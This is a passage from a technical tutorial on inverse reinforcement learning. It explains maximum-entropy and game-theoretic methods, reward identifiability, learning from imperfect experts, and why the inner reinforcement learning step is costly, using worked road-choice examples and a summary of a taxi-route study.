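To find their values, the learner maximises the average log probability of the demonstrated paths, which is w·μ_E − log Z(w). The derivative of log Z(w) is the average of f(ζ) under the model, or in other words the feature expectations of the policy π_w that belongs to these weights. The gradient is therefore

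μ_E − μ(π_w)

If the expert collects more scenery than the model does, the learner raises the weight on scenery, and it stops when all the totals match. The function being maximized has no false peaks, so small steps along the gradient lead to the maximum if there is one. Each step adds the difference between the expert's and the model's totals to the existing weights, so the weights remain when the difference reaches zero. The projection method instead uses the same kind of difference as its weights, so they become zero at an exact match.

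Suppose an expert takes C on 80% of trips, A on 15% and B on 5%, which gives feature expectations of (0.63, 0.53). The fitted weights are about (11.7, 10.6), so speed gets 0.52 of the total weight. The occasional trips on A and B make this estimate more precise, because under the model a driver who takes A more often than B must care slightly more about speed.

An expert who always chooses C provides no such clue. No finite weights make the probability of C exactly 1, so the learner can keep increasing them indefinitely. With any speed share strictly between 0.4 and 0.6, large enough weights bring the probability as close to 1 as desired. The method therefore leaves the same range of possible speed shares as before. A learner that starts from zero weights ends up with equal shares, but only because the roads are symmetrical.

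### When the outcome of an action is uncertain

The path formula needs a correction when chance affects the outcome. Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's probability by the chances of its transitions, and described the result as an approximation. Gleave and Toyer give an example where it fails. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a long, safe route, or take a shortcut that has a 50% chance of reaching the goal and a 50% chance of ending in a state worth −100. The approximate model in effect lets the agent choose the lucky outcome, with a penalty of only log 2. If the discount factor is low enough, the model predicts that the agent will take the shortcut, although the safe route always has the higher expected value.

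The causal form, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in 2010, counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. For each set of weights, the learner maximises

H(π) + w·(μ(π) − μ_E), where H(π) = E[ −Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

The term w·μ_E doesn't depend on the policy. What remains is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward w·φ and a bonus for acting unpredictably. Its solution comes from these three equations, in which φ may depend on the action as well as the state:

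Q(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ e^(Q(s, a))

π(a|s) = e^(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here Q is the value of taking an action in a state, and V is a softened version of the value of the best action. The gradient for the weights is still μ_E − μ(π_w), and the learner still must solve an inner problem each time the weights change.

### What maximum entropy settles

The method determines which policy to use and returns a single policy instead of a mixture. It also rules out the reward that is zero everywhere, because that reward now predicts that a driver takes each of the three roads equally often. The size of the weights also becomes meaningful, since larger weights describe a more consistent driver.

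The ambiguity from reward shaping remains. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, in a fixed environment, two rewards give the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ only by a shaping term and by changes that affect only situations the optimal policy never reaches. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the corresponding result for discounted problems. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to define one standard reward among the equivalent rewards, then estimates it. This makes the estimation target definite, but the expert's own reward may be a different one of the equivalent rewards.

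A short list of features rules out many of these alternatives, because a shaping term matters only if some choice of weights can express it. On Abbeel and Ng's grid, every cell belongs to exactly one of 64 regions, so adding a constant to all 64 weights changes every policy's value equally and can't be detected. On the three roads, no change to the two weights shifts every policy's value equally, so an expert who is random in exactly the way the model assumes would reveal both weights in full.

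Gleave and Toyer give a condition under which a reward that depends only on the state can be recovered up to a constant. Transitions must be deterministic, and any two states must be linked by a chain in which each neighbouring pair can be reached in one step from a common state. A chequerboard on which every action leads to an adjacent square fails this condition, because no square leads to both a black square and a white one. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1 from that of every white square does not change behaviour, since every route alternates between the colours. If the agent can also stay where it is, all the squares are linked, and an expert who prefers black squares can show it by staying on one.

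### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 12 weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The data covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving, in about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the rest and tested the predictions on the other 7,403 trips.

The road network had more than 300,000 segments, each a state, and 900,000 possible moves between them. A path's 22 features were its miles on each type of road, at each speed level and with each number of lanes, and its number of turns of each kind. The researchers assumed the same weights for every destination. To save time, they considered only a limited set of reasonably good paths for each trip.

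"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compares its method with three others. One predicts the fastest route, and another is maximum margin planning. The third, an action-based model, assumes that drivers choose each turn according to how good the best route after it is. This model can give equally good routes different probabilities. If two of three equally good routes share their first turn, it gives those two 25% each and the other 50%, while the maximum-entropy model gives each a third.

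| Method | Average share of route predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log probability of the actual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

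The maximum-entropy model was significantly better on every measure. It led the best rival by only about one percentage point in predicting a single route. Its lead in log probability was larger, and means that it typically gave the route a driver took almost three times as much probability as the action-based model did. This larger lead matters for uses that need probabilities, such as guessing a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the same kind of taxi data to predict the next turn, the route and the destination.

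These tests measure prediction and don't show that the weights match the drivers' own. Nobody knows the true weights, and the model used one set for all 25 drivers. But each destination creates a slightly different problem with the same weights, so the data probably narrowed down the weights more than thousands of trips to one place would have.

### Returning the whole set

If the demonstrations fit many rewards, an algorithm can return all of them. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a shift in recent research towards learning this whole set, usually called the feasible set, but finds no consensus on how to choose a reward from it. The choice must eventually be made, because a robot needs a reward to decide how to act in a new environment.

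Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three groups, which behave differently if road C closes and the feasible speed weights run from 0.4 to 0.6:

- Best-case methods pick any feasible reward and trust it. The learner might choose B when the expert would choose A, and lose up to 0.2.
- Worst-case methods minimise the largest possible loss. The learner tosses a coin between A and B and loses at most 0.1.
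- Average-case methods minimise the average loss over the set. If all speed weights in the range count equally, A, B and the coin toss all lose 0.05 on average.

The average-case approach is easy to carry out once the learner knows the average, or centroid, of the feasible rewards. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so the best policy for this average reward also has the smallest average loss.

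Choosing what to average over is difficult. Lazzati and Metelli prove that giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others, even though it looks neutral. A similar effect occurs with the three roads, where a random weight vector makes A the best road about seven times as often as C. Lazzati and Metelli propose limiting the values that a reward can produce instead of the reward itself, which gives every deterministic policy the same share of the rewards.

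The centroid then has a simple formula. If the expert always takes the same action in each state, the reward is 1 for that action and 0 for any other action in the states the expert visits. For a maximum-entropy expert, the reward is log π_E(a|s), the log probability that the expert takes action a in state s. The learner can estimate both from recordings alone, without knowing the transition probabilities. If the assumed model of the expert is right, planning with the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is also optimal under the expert's reward.

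But this reward looks very much like a copy of the expert's policy. Lazzati and Metelli tested it on a 10×10 grid after reversing the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The new policy tended to repeat the expert's actions in the cells the expert had visited. That is reasonable if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but wrong if the expert was trying to get somewhere. When the reward can be any function of state and action, we can't tell from the demonstrations which of these is true. A designer rules out a reward for pressing "left" by choosing features such as speed and scenery.

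### More experts and more environments

A second expert with the same goal can shrink the feasible set, even if that expert is less skilled. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and keeps only the rewards that respect every limit. Suppose one driver takes C and is known to be optimal, and another takes A and is known to lose at most 0.05. A has a value of w₁ and C has a value of 0.6, so w₁ must be at least 0.55, and its range shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to 0.55–0.6. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set gets strictly smaller if the new demonstrator's limit is tight enough for the amount of time that demonstrator spends on states and actions no earlier demonstrator tried.

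Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20×20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew the right action at only one portal. Under the learned reward, the shortfall of the truly optimal policy fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. The shortfall for a maximum-entropy baseline hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits a single reward to the pooled data, and almost all the demonstrators do the wrong thing at any one portal. The advantage depends on the limits, which the method takes as given. If the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them by trial and error.

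Watching the same expert in a different environment can help even more. If road C closes and the expert moves to A, w₁ must be at least 0.5, so one trip halves the range. Offering the expert a choice between A and a new road with features (0.55, 0.55) would halve it again. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that a learned reward is guaranteed to transfer if the environments' transition tables are different enough (linearly independent), even when the reward is not fully identified.

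Larian and colleagues choose environments that rule out different sets of weights, then ask for feedback that takes little effort to give within each one. On new environments, the rewards learned this way led to much better behaviour than rewards learned from the same amount of feedback spread evenly.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for the next demonstration. They measure how informative an environment is by how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to a small change in the reward weights. If changing the weights in some direction would not affect that behaviour, no number of demonstrations there can help estimate the weights in that direction. The learner first visits every available environment in turn to get a rough estimate. After that, it always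 requests a demonstration in the environment that would add the most information to what it has already gathered.

Villin and colleagues prove that the learner's largest shortfall over the available environments is roughly proportional to 1/n after n rounds of demonstrations, however many environments there are. The proof assumes linear rewards and a maximum-entropy expert whose degree of randomness is known. If the expert departs from this model, the shortfall includes an added error proportional to the departure. In their experiments, the method learned a reward that transferred equally well from as few as one-fifth as many demonstrations as the methods they compared it with.

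## What happens when the expert makes mistakes or a feature is missing?

A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations also matches the expert's mistakes. Suppose a driver values speed and scenery equally but has never heard of road C, and alternates between roads A and B. Starting from A, the projection method finds B in its first inner step and matches the driver's feature expectations of (0.5, 0.5) by choosing between A and B with a fair coin toss. It then stops, with a value of 0.5 under the driver's weights, and never tries road C, which would give 0.6.

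C offers more speed and more scenery than the expert's average, so it is better for anyone who likes both. But the loop allows negative weights. Under weights of (−0.5, −0.5), A and B are each worth −0.5 and C is worth −0.6, so alternating between A and B is optimal. We can't tell from the demonstrations alone whether this driver is making a mistake or dislikes both speed and scenery.

### A game against the weights

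Syed and Schapire settle this question by assuming that every weight is zero or more and that the weights add up to 1. The designer therefore has to define each feature so that more of it is never bad, for example by using the absence of a collision as a feature.

They then treat the problem as a game. The learner chooses a mixed policy ψ, and an opponent chooses the weights that make ψ look worst compared with the expert. The result under best play is the value of the game:

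v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest, so the learner tries to make its smallest lead as large as possible. Road C gives the learner a lead of 0.1 over the alternating driver in both features. No mixture gives a lead of more than 0.1 in both, because speed and scenery never add up to more than 1.2. The value of the game is therefore 0.1.

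The value of the game is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it would be the same if the opponent had to choose the weights first. The learner could then reply with the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert. So the learner is guaranteed to match the expert's value and can exceed it by any amount.

### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

A table of the game would need a column for every deterministic policy. Syed and Schapire avoid this by using an algorithm that Freund and Schapire had developed for very large games. The designer fixes the number of rounds T in advance, and the features may range from −1 to 1.

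1. Give every feature i a score Wᵢ of 1.
2. Divide the scores by their sum to get the weights w.
3. Run the inner step to find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), and calculate its feature expectations μ.
4. For each feature, calculate gᵢ = ((1−γ)(μᵢ − μ_E,ᵢ) + 2)/4, which is the learner's lead rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
5. Multiply each Wᵢ by β to the power gᵢ, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/T)).
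6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until T rounds are complete, then return a mixture that picks each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

Since β is less than 1, weight shifts from features where the learner is far ahead to features where it lags. With the alternating driver as the expert, the weights start at (0.5, 0.5) and the inner step picks C. The learner's lead is the same on both features, so the weights don't change, every later round also picks C, and the learner earns 0.6.

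The outcome is different if the expert always takes A. The first round again picks C, which scores below the expert on speed, so the weight on speed rises. With T = 100, the inner step picks C in 30 rounds and A in 70. With T = 10,000, C's share falls below 3%. The value of this game is 0, because an expert who cares only about speed is right to take A. If the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), taking A is a mistake, and the learner copies most of it. The algorithm guarantees an improvement only when some policy beats the expert in every feature.

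Zahavy and colleagues give a short proof of the guarantee. In each round t, the learner's policy is the best reply to the weights wₜ, so its lead is at least v*:

v* ≤ (1/T) Σ wₜ·(μₜ − μ_E)

Multiplicative updates serve the opponent nearly as well as the best fixed weights chosen with hindsight. Since the average of the μₜ is μ(ψ), this gives

(1/T) Σ wₜ·(μₜ − μ_E) ≤ min over w of w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E) + O( √(log k/T)/(1−γ) )

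Under any allowed weights, the mixture's value therefore exceeds the expert's by at least v* minus the last term. The algorithm needs O(log k/((1−γ)²ε²)) rounds to reduce that term to ε. With 64 features, log k is about 4, whereas the Frank–Wolfe bound for the projection method has a factor of 64. But Zahavy and colleagues note that methods of this type cannot improve on 1/ε², so they can't reach the geometric rate that away steps allow.

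### Learning from bad drivers

Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with the projection method in a simple driving game on a three-lane motorway. The features rewarded driving fast, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed and didn't care about collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
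|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game algorithm | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game algorithm | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game algorithm, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method copied both the fast expert and the bad one. The game algorithm had half as many collisions as the fast expert. It didn't slow down to avoid the rest, because driving slower would make it do worse than the expert if only speed mattered. It ignored the bad expert almost completely.

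The last row comes from running the algorithm with μ_E set to zero, which needs no demonstrations. On these measures, the resulting policy matches the one learned from the bad expert. The version without an expert also picks C on the three roads. In both cases the improvement comes from the designer's knowledge of which features are good. That knowledge would also prevent the algorithm from learning Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" style, because the algorithm would treat hitting cars as a mistake.

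*Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (Syed, 2010) tested the algorithm with three experts, each optimal for one driving feature and mediocre at the other two. The learned policies scored 19% to 39% more than the experts, averaged over 10,000 random choices of the true weights.

Syed also shows that the units of the features can change the result. If the designer halves every scenery value and the alternating driver is the expert, the best strategy in the game now takes B instead of C on one trip in 16, to make up for the smaller scenery lead. Matching the expert exactly would give the same result in any units.

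### When the signs are unknown

If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire include both the feature and its negative. This at most doubles the number of features, but it removes the chance to improve on the expert in that feature. If the learner's total for the feature is higher than the expert's by d, its total for the negative is higher by −d. The opponent can always choose the worse of the two, which leaves the learner with a lead of −|d|. Since the value of the game can't be below zero, the learner's best strategy must have d = 0.

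If the weights on speed and scenery can be positive or negative, the opponent can respond to C by putting all the weight on negative speed, which leaves the learner 0.1 behind. So the learner has to go back to the coin toss between A and B.

### Rewards outside the feature list

So far, the true reward has been a weighted sum of the learner's features. Now suppose it has another part, e(s), that no choice of weights can express:

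R*(s) = w*·φ(s) + e(s), with |e(s)| ≤ e_max in every state

A policy's value then has an extra term:

V(π) = w*·μ(π) + E[ Σ γᵗ e(sₜ) ]

The extra term is at most e_max × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = e_max/(1−γ) in size. In the worst case, the expert gains that amount and the learner loses it. A learner whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's therefore satisfies

|V(π) − V(π_E)| ≤ ε + 2e_max/(1−γ)

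Abbeel and Ng state the extra loss only as O(e_max), which omits the constant factor 2/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 this factor is 200, so an unexplained reward of 0.01 per step can reduce total value by 2. More demonstrations and rounds reduce ε but not this loss.

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example in which the learner lacks the features it needs to tell high-reward cells from low-reward ones. Five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and an agent starts in any of them with equal probability. The expert moves right and then alternates between the last two cells. The learner's only feature records whether the agent is in the middle cell. A policy that moves left and then alternates between the first two cells has the same expected total for this feature, so it counts as a perfect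 match. By symmetry, its value is the negative of the expert's.

In this case, a worse demonstration is safer. If the expert alternates between the third and fourth cells, the only other deterministic policy that matches it alternates between the second and third. That is much less harmful than ending up at the far left.

Haug and colleagues measure the danger by the "teaching risk" ρ. When the learner lacks some of the features, ρ is the length of the vector of true weights on the missing ones. If the full vector of true weights has length 1, the difference in value is at most ε + ρD, where D is the largest distance between two policies' full feature expectations. In the five-cell example, the learner's only feature has a true weight of zero, so ρ is 1, the highest possible. Haug and colleagues propose that the teacher add features, choosing at each step the one that reduces ρ most.

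### The price of a longer list

A designer can defend the linear reward by including every feature that might matter, since the weights on irrelevant features can be zero. A long enough list of features makes e_max as small as desired.

Adding features needn't require many more demonstrations. In Abbeel and Ng's bound, the number of demonstrations grows like k log k, where k is the number of features, so going from 64 features to 6,400 multiplies it by about 160 at a 5% chance of failure. In Syed and Schapire's bound, k appears only inside the logarithm, and the same change multiplies the number by about 1.6. When the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the error in the value can't exceed the largest error in any single feature, so errors don't accumulate across features. Syed and Schapire believe this part of their analysis also applies to the projection method.

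A longer list of features does make it harder to improve on the expert, because each new feature gives the opponent another option. Suppose C is a toll road, and the designer adds a feature that is 1 on toll-free roads. The alternating driver never pays a toll, so any trip on C lowers the learner's value for this feature below the driver's. The value of the game falls from 0.1 to 0, and the learner returns to alternating between A and B, even if the driver doesn't mind tolls. Syed describes the number of features as a measure of how little the learner knows about the reward. The task becomes ordinary reinforcement learning if there is a single feature that is known to be good, while a learner given a feature and its negative for every state can only copy the expert.

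### Is it a mistake or missing data?

A designer can't add a feature that nobody recorded. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors always choose treatment A for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If the data omit blood pressure, standard methods may infer that B is the better treatment and that every choice of A was a mistake.

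The alternating driver may have a similar explanation. Perhaps the driver cares only about scenery on sunny days and only about speed on wet ones, and half the days are sunny. Taking B in the sun and A in the rain then earns 1 on every trip. A learner that doesn't record the weather and tosses a coin to choose between A and B matches both totals but earns only 0.5 on average. The game's choice, C, earns 0.6, so it no longer improves on the expert.

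Benac and colleagues estimate how much information would have to be missing for the experts to have been right. They first fit one reward to all the recorded data. They then keep that reward fixed and, for each trajectory, look for the smallest adjustments to it that make the recorded actions close to optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the data may lack something important. When the researchers deliberately removed information in tests, the adjustments grew with the amount removed. The method can't recover the missing information, and it assumes that the experts were competent. Someone who trusts the data over the experts could read the same adjustments as a measure of the experts' errors.

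### Wrong assumptions about the expert

The bound on the difference in value holds for any expert, so feature matching doesn't assume that the expert is rational. Inferring the expert's reward, however, requires a model of how the expert turns preferences into actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how wrong that model can be before the learned reward no longer has the same optimal policies as the true one.

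If the model assumes that the expert is optimal, any departure from optimal behavior can lead to a wrong reward. Boltzmann rationality is a more forgiving model, in which the expert takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value under optimal play afterwards and β sets how consistent the expert is. This model still works for any expert who takes the best actions most often and every other action occasionally, so it tolerates random slips but not systematic avoidance of the best action. The maximum-entropy model's tolerance falls somewhere between the two.

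None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that an error in either, however small, can leave the learned reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. The distance ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

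Raising the potential on road A from 2 to 100 in the earlier reward shaping example shows how this can happen. A learner that assumes γ = 0.5 can't detect the shaping term, because the later penalties cancel the bonus of 50 for turning onto A. If the true discount factor is 0.51, the penalties add up to about 52, and A is worth about 2 less than the learner calculates. Raising the potential further increases this difference without limit.

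These are worst cases, and a short feature list, like the one for the three roads, can rule them out. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but point out that the restricted set must still include the true reward. Adding features makes that more likely, but it can also make the harmful shaping terms possible again.

The maximum-entropy method of Villin and colleagues tolerates an expert who is more or less random than assumed, because this only rescales the learned weights. Other departures from the model cause error that more demonstrations can't remove.

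Kim and colleagues need only a limit on how much value each expert loses, not a model of the expert's choices. Suppose we know that the alternating driver loses at most 0.1 compared with the best road, and that the weights add up to 1. The driver's value is then 0.5 whatever the weights are, so no road can be worth more than 0.6. This restricts the weight on speed to between 0.4 and 0.6, and C is a best road for any weight in that range. The learner can therefore identify C as a best road even though the driver has never used it.

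They also tried the approach on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. Averaged over one to five demonstrators, the trained model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for a maximum-entropy baseline. A reward that scored every answer equally would get 50%, so the baseline had learned to score the demonstrators' mistakes above correct answers.

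## Why is the inner reinforcement learning step the bottleneck?

The bounds on the loop's length limit the number of rounds but not the work in each one. Each round's inner step is a full reinforcement learning problem. Syed and Schapire's game algorithm needs fewer rounds, but it still solves such a problem in every round. In 2008, Syed and colleagues noted that all the existing algorithms for the task used an MDP solver this way.

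### The cost of one round

The learner has to choose weights, find the best policy for them and calculate that policy's feature expectations. Syed and Schapire describe only the last two steps as requiring a lot of computation. Abbeel and Ng's 128 by 128 grid shows how unequally the computation is divided among the steps.

With 16,384 states and 4 actions, the grid has 65,536 state-action pairs. Abbeel and Ng solved it by value iteration, which starts from a guess at the value of every state and sweeps through the table, replacing each guess by

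V(s) ← R(s) + γ × max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)

Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 460 sweeps, or 30 million state-action updates. The same reduction takes 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999.

Calculating the feature expectations takes less computation, because the policy is now fixed and each state has only one action to consider. Similar sweeps give the expected discounted visits to every state, and the feature expectations follow from those. Syed and Schapire mention solving one system of linear equations per feature instead, which would mean 64 systems on this grid.

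The quadratic program for the weights has 65 unknowns, and after 30 rounds it has 30 conditions on the expert's lead. The figures below are rough estimates for one round at that stage.

| Part of the round | Work on the grid | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, projection method | 200 multiplications | Features |
| Weights, quadratic program | At most about a million multiplications | Features and rounds |
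| Best policy | 30 million updates | States, actions and 1/(1−γ) |
| Feature expectations | 7.5 million updates | States and 1/(1−γ) |

The inner step becomes a serious obstacle as the state space grows, although a modern computer could run all 30 rounds on this grid in a few seconds. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that the number of states is exponential in the number of quantities needed to describe a state. The grid needs two coordinates, while LittleDog, the four-legged robot, has 12 motorised joints. With only ten positions per joint, it has 10¹² states, before counting velocities. A single sweep would visit over 100,000 times as many states as all 460 sweeps on the grid. The program for the weights would stay the same size if the number of features did.

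A better solver helps only up to a point. Zahavy and colleagues cite a proof that policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, runs in time polynomial in the size of the table when rewards are discounted. For a table of size 10¹², that is still too slow to be practical.

### Learning the policy by trial and error

Abbeel and Ng got a table for their driving simulator by dividing the continuous situations into a limited number of cases. Where that is impractical, the learner has to find each round's policy by trying actions and observing the results. It sees one outcome at a time instead of reading the probabilities from a table, and it gets no information about situations it never reaches. It also has to estimate the new policy's feature expectations by running the policy repeatedly.

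The learner now needs interactions, the steps it takes in the world or a simulator, as well as computation. Value iteration on the grid performs 30 million updates without taking any steps. By contrast, *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) allowed a million steps for each method that learned to control simulated walking robots without a model of their dynamics. At ten decisions a second, the rate in the 2004 driving simulator, a million steps would be 28 hours of driving, compared with the two minutes that the demonstrations there lasted.

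Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, note that trial runs take a lot of computing in detailed simulators and can damage a real robot. More computing power doesn't make that damage acceptable. Abbeel and Ng, in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an autonomous helicopter, which may well crash if it explores too aggressively.

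### A maze with a trillion dead ends

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that the interactions this search needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. In some tasks with T steps and |A| actions available at each step, a standard loop needs on the order of |A|^T interactions to bring the learner's shortfall against the expert below half of the best possible value.

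The proof uses a tree-shaped maze. Every junction has |A| corridors, each leading to a new junction, and routes never rejoin after they split. After T choices, a route ends at one of |A|^T dead ends, only one of which holds a reward of 1. The others hold nothing. The expert reaches the reward by always taking the leftmost corridor. A learner scores 0 whether it goes wrong at the first junction or only at the last, so it can't tell from its failures whether it is getting closer and has to try the routes one by one.

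With 4 actions and 20 steps, there are about 1.1 × 10¹² routes. A simulator running a million routes per second would need almost 13 days to try them all, and with 30 steps it would need more than 36,000 years.

Feature matching can fail in the maze even with a single feature, one that is 1 at the rewarded dead end and 0 everywhere else. The expert's total is 1 and the first policy's is almost certainly 0, so the first weights reward reaching that dead end. One successful round of reinforcement learning would then match the expert's total, but that round may take a trillion attempts. The learner has a recording of the expert walking straight to the reward, but the standard loop uses it only to set the weights, not to guide the search.

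The learner may also have to search more than once. In a similar tree in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the reward in each round gives a spurious point for reaching some dead end the expert never visits. When that point moves, the learner has to explore the tree again. Training on the average of all the rewards so far doesn't avoid the problem. Swamy and colleagues note that several dead ends may then hold rewards of different sizes, so the learner still has to check them all.

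The maze is a worst case because nothing along the way shows whether a turn was correct. Wu and Choudhury experimented with a tree that rewards every correct turn. In a tree like that, a learner can work out the correct turn one junction at a time, so with 4 actions and 20 steps it needs at most 80 attempts instead of 10¹².

Real tasks fall in between, and some are close to the bad end. In a simulated maze that a four-legged robot has to cross, all the earlier interactive methods that Ren and colleagues tried scored zero. Behavioural cloning, which learns without interaction, scored higher than one of the researchers' new methods.

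### An easier problem turned into a harder one

In computer science, a reduction solves one problem by using a method for another. This is normally worth doing because the second problem is easier, or at least already has a good method. Swamy and colleagues argue that the loop instead turns imitation into a harder problem, and Wu and Choudhury call this a "strange inversion". In the maze, a learner could imitate the expert by copying 20 turns from one recording. The loop replaces that task with a search for the best policy under an invented reward, and repeats the search every round.

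Imitation ought to be easier because the demonstrations show where a good policy spends its time. Swamy and colleagues compare this to knowing some waypoints along the shortest path through a maze, which makes most exploration unnecessary.

The inner step does let the learner practise recovering from its mistakes, though. Wu and Choudhury changed their tree so that a random action replaced the learner's choice 20% of the time, and they added an action for going back up. The demonstrations contained no slips, and the cloned policy couldn't find its way back after one, but an inverse reinforcement learning method that practised in the tree could. Swamy and colleagues describe the same trade-off in terms of the task's length, T. Standard inverse reinforcement learning may take time exponential in T, but its loss grows only in proportion to T, while the loss from cloning can grow in proportion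 to T².

### How good does the inner solution have to be?

The inner step only has to find a policy that does at least as well as the expert under the current weights, because the convergence proof requires no more than that. Many policies can meet this condition, not just the best one.

In the three-road example, the expert takes C and the loop starts with A. The first weights make B worth 0.83 and C only 0.17, so the inner step picks B and the loop needs another round to find C. If a less accurate solver had returned C, which scores a fifth as much as B but the same as the expert, the loop would have finished immediately. A policy that takes B on 52% of trips and A on the rest also scores as well as the expert. Projecting through that policy gives the same even mix of A and B as projecting through B, so the less accurate solution makes exactly as much progress.

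Swamy and colleagues conclude that an "expert-competitive response" is enough. The expert can be far from optimal under a given round's reward, as it is here in round 1. A learner searching for the true optimum may then spend a lot of effort exploring places the expert never goes, for no benefit. This is easy to miss, and Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they got a closely related question wrong in an earlier draft.

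Ren and colleagues relax the condition further. They prove that the learner only has to keep up with the expert on average over the rounds, provided that the loop adjusts the weights by a suitable rule, such as the multiplicative updates in Syed and Schapire's game. For a linear reward, their result becomes

w*·μ_E − w*·μ̄ ≤ (1/n) Σ wᵢ·(μ_E − μᵢ) + rₙ

Here wᵢ and μᵢ are the weights and feature expectations from round i, and μ̄ is the feature expectations of the mixture that picks each of the n policies equally often. The left-hand side is the learner's average shortfall under the true weights. The sum gives its average shortfall under the weights the loop used. The last term, rₙ, is how much larger that average would have been under the fixed weights that are worst for the learner in hindsight. The inequality holds because the true weights can't be worse for the learner than these. With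 a suitable rule for choosing the weights, rₙ shrinks towards zero as n grows.

A good round can therefore offset a bad one. If the learner is 0.2 behind the expert in half of the rounds and 0.1 ahead in the other half, its average loss is only 0.05.

### When the learner falls short of the expert

Trial and error may not find even an expert-competitive policy. Suppose that, under weights scaled to length 1, the new policy scores δ less than the expert. Let t be the current distance to the expert's feature expectations and p the step from the current mixture to the new policy. If δ is less than t, the projection method still makes progress:

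t_new² = t² × (1 − (t − δ)²/‖p‖²)

With shortfalls of 0.05, the loop should still bring the distance down to about 0.05, but more and more slowly as it gets close. Once δ is at least t, moving towards the new policy can't bring the mixture any closer to the expert, so the learner sets α to zero and the mixture and weights stay the same. The max-margin version also stalls, because the expert already beats the new policy by at least t, so adding that policy to the list doesn't change the best weights. A deterministic solver would then repeat the same round for ever.

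This happens in the maze with one feature, where the expert's total is 1, the learner's is 0, and every failed search leaves both δ and t at 1.

The loop calculates the margin from the feature expectations of policies it has found, so a poor inner step can't make it stop early if those feature expectations are accurate. The failure is visible as a margin that doesn't shrink, but its cause is harder to find. The solver may be too weak, the expert may be able to do something the learner can't, or the estimate of the expert's totals may lie outside the polytope.

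Syed and Schapire show that their algorithm's guarantee weakens by ε_P + 2ε_F if every inner solution is within ε_P of the best and every estimated feature total is within ε_F of its true value. With ε_P = 0.05 and ε_F = 0.02, the guarantee weakens by 0.09. Running more rounds neither removes nor increases this loss.

### When a fast planner is available

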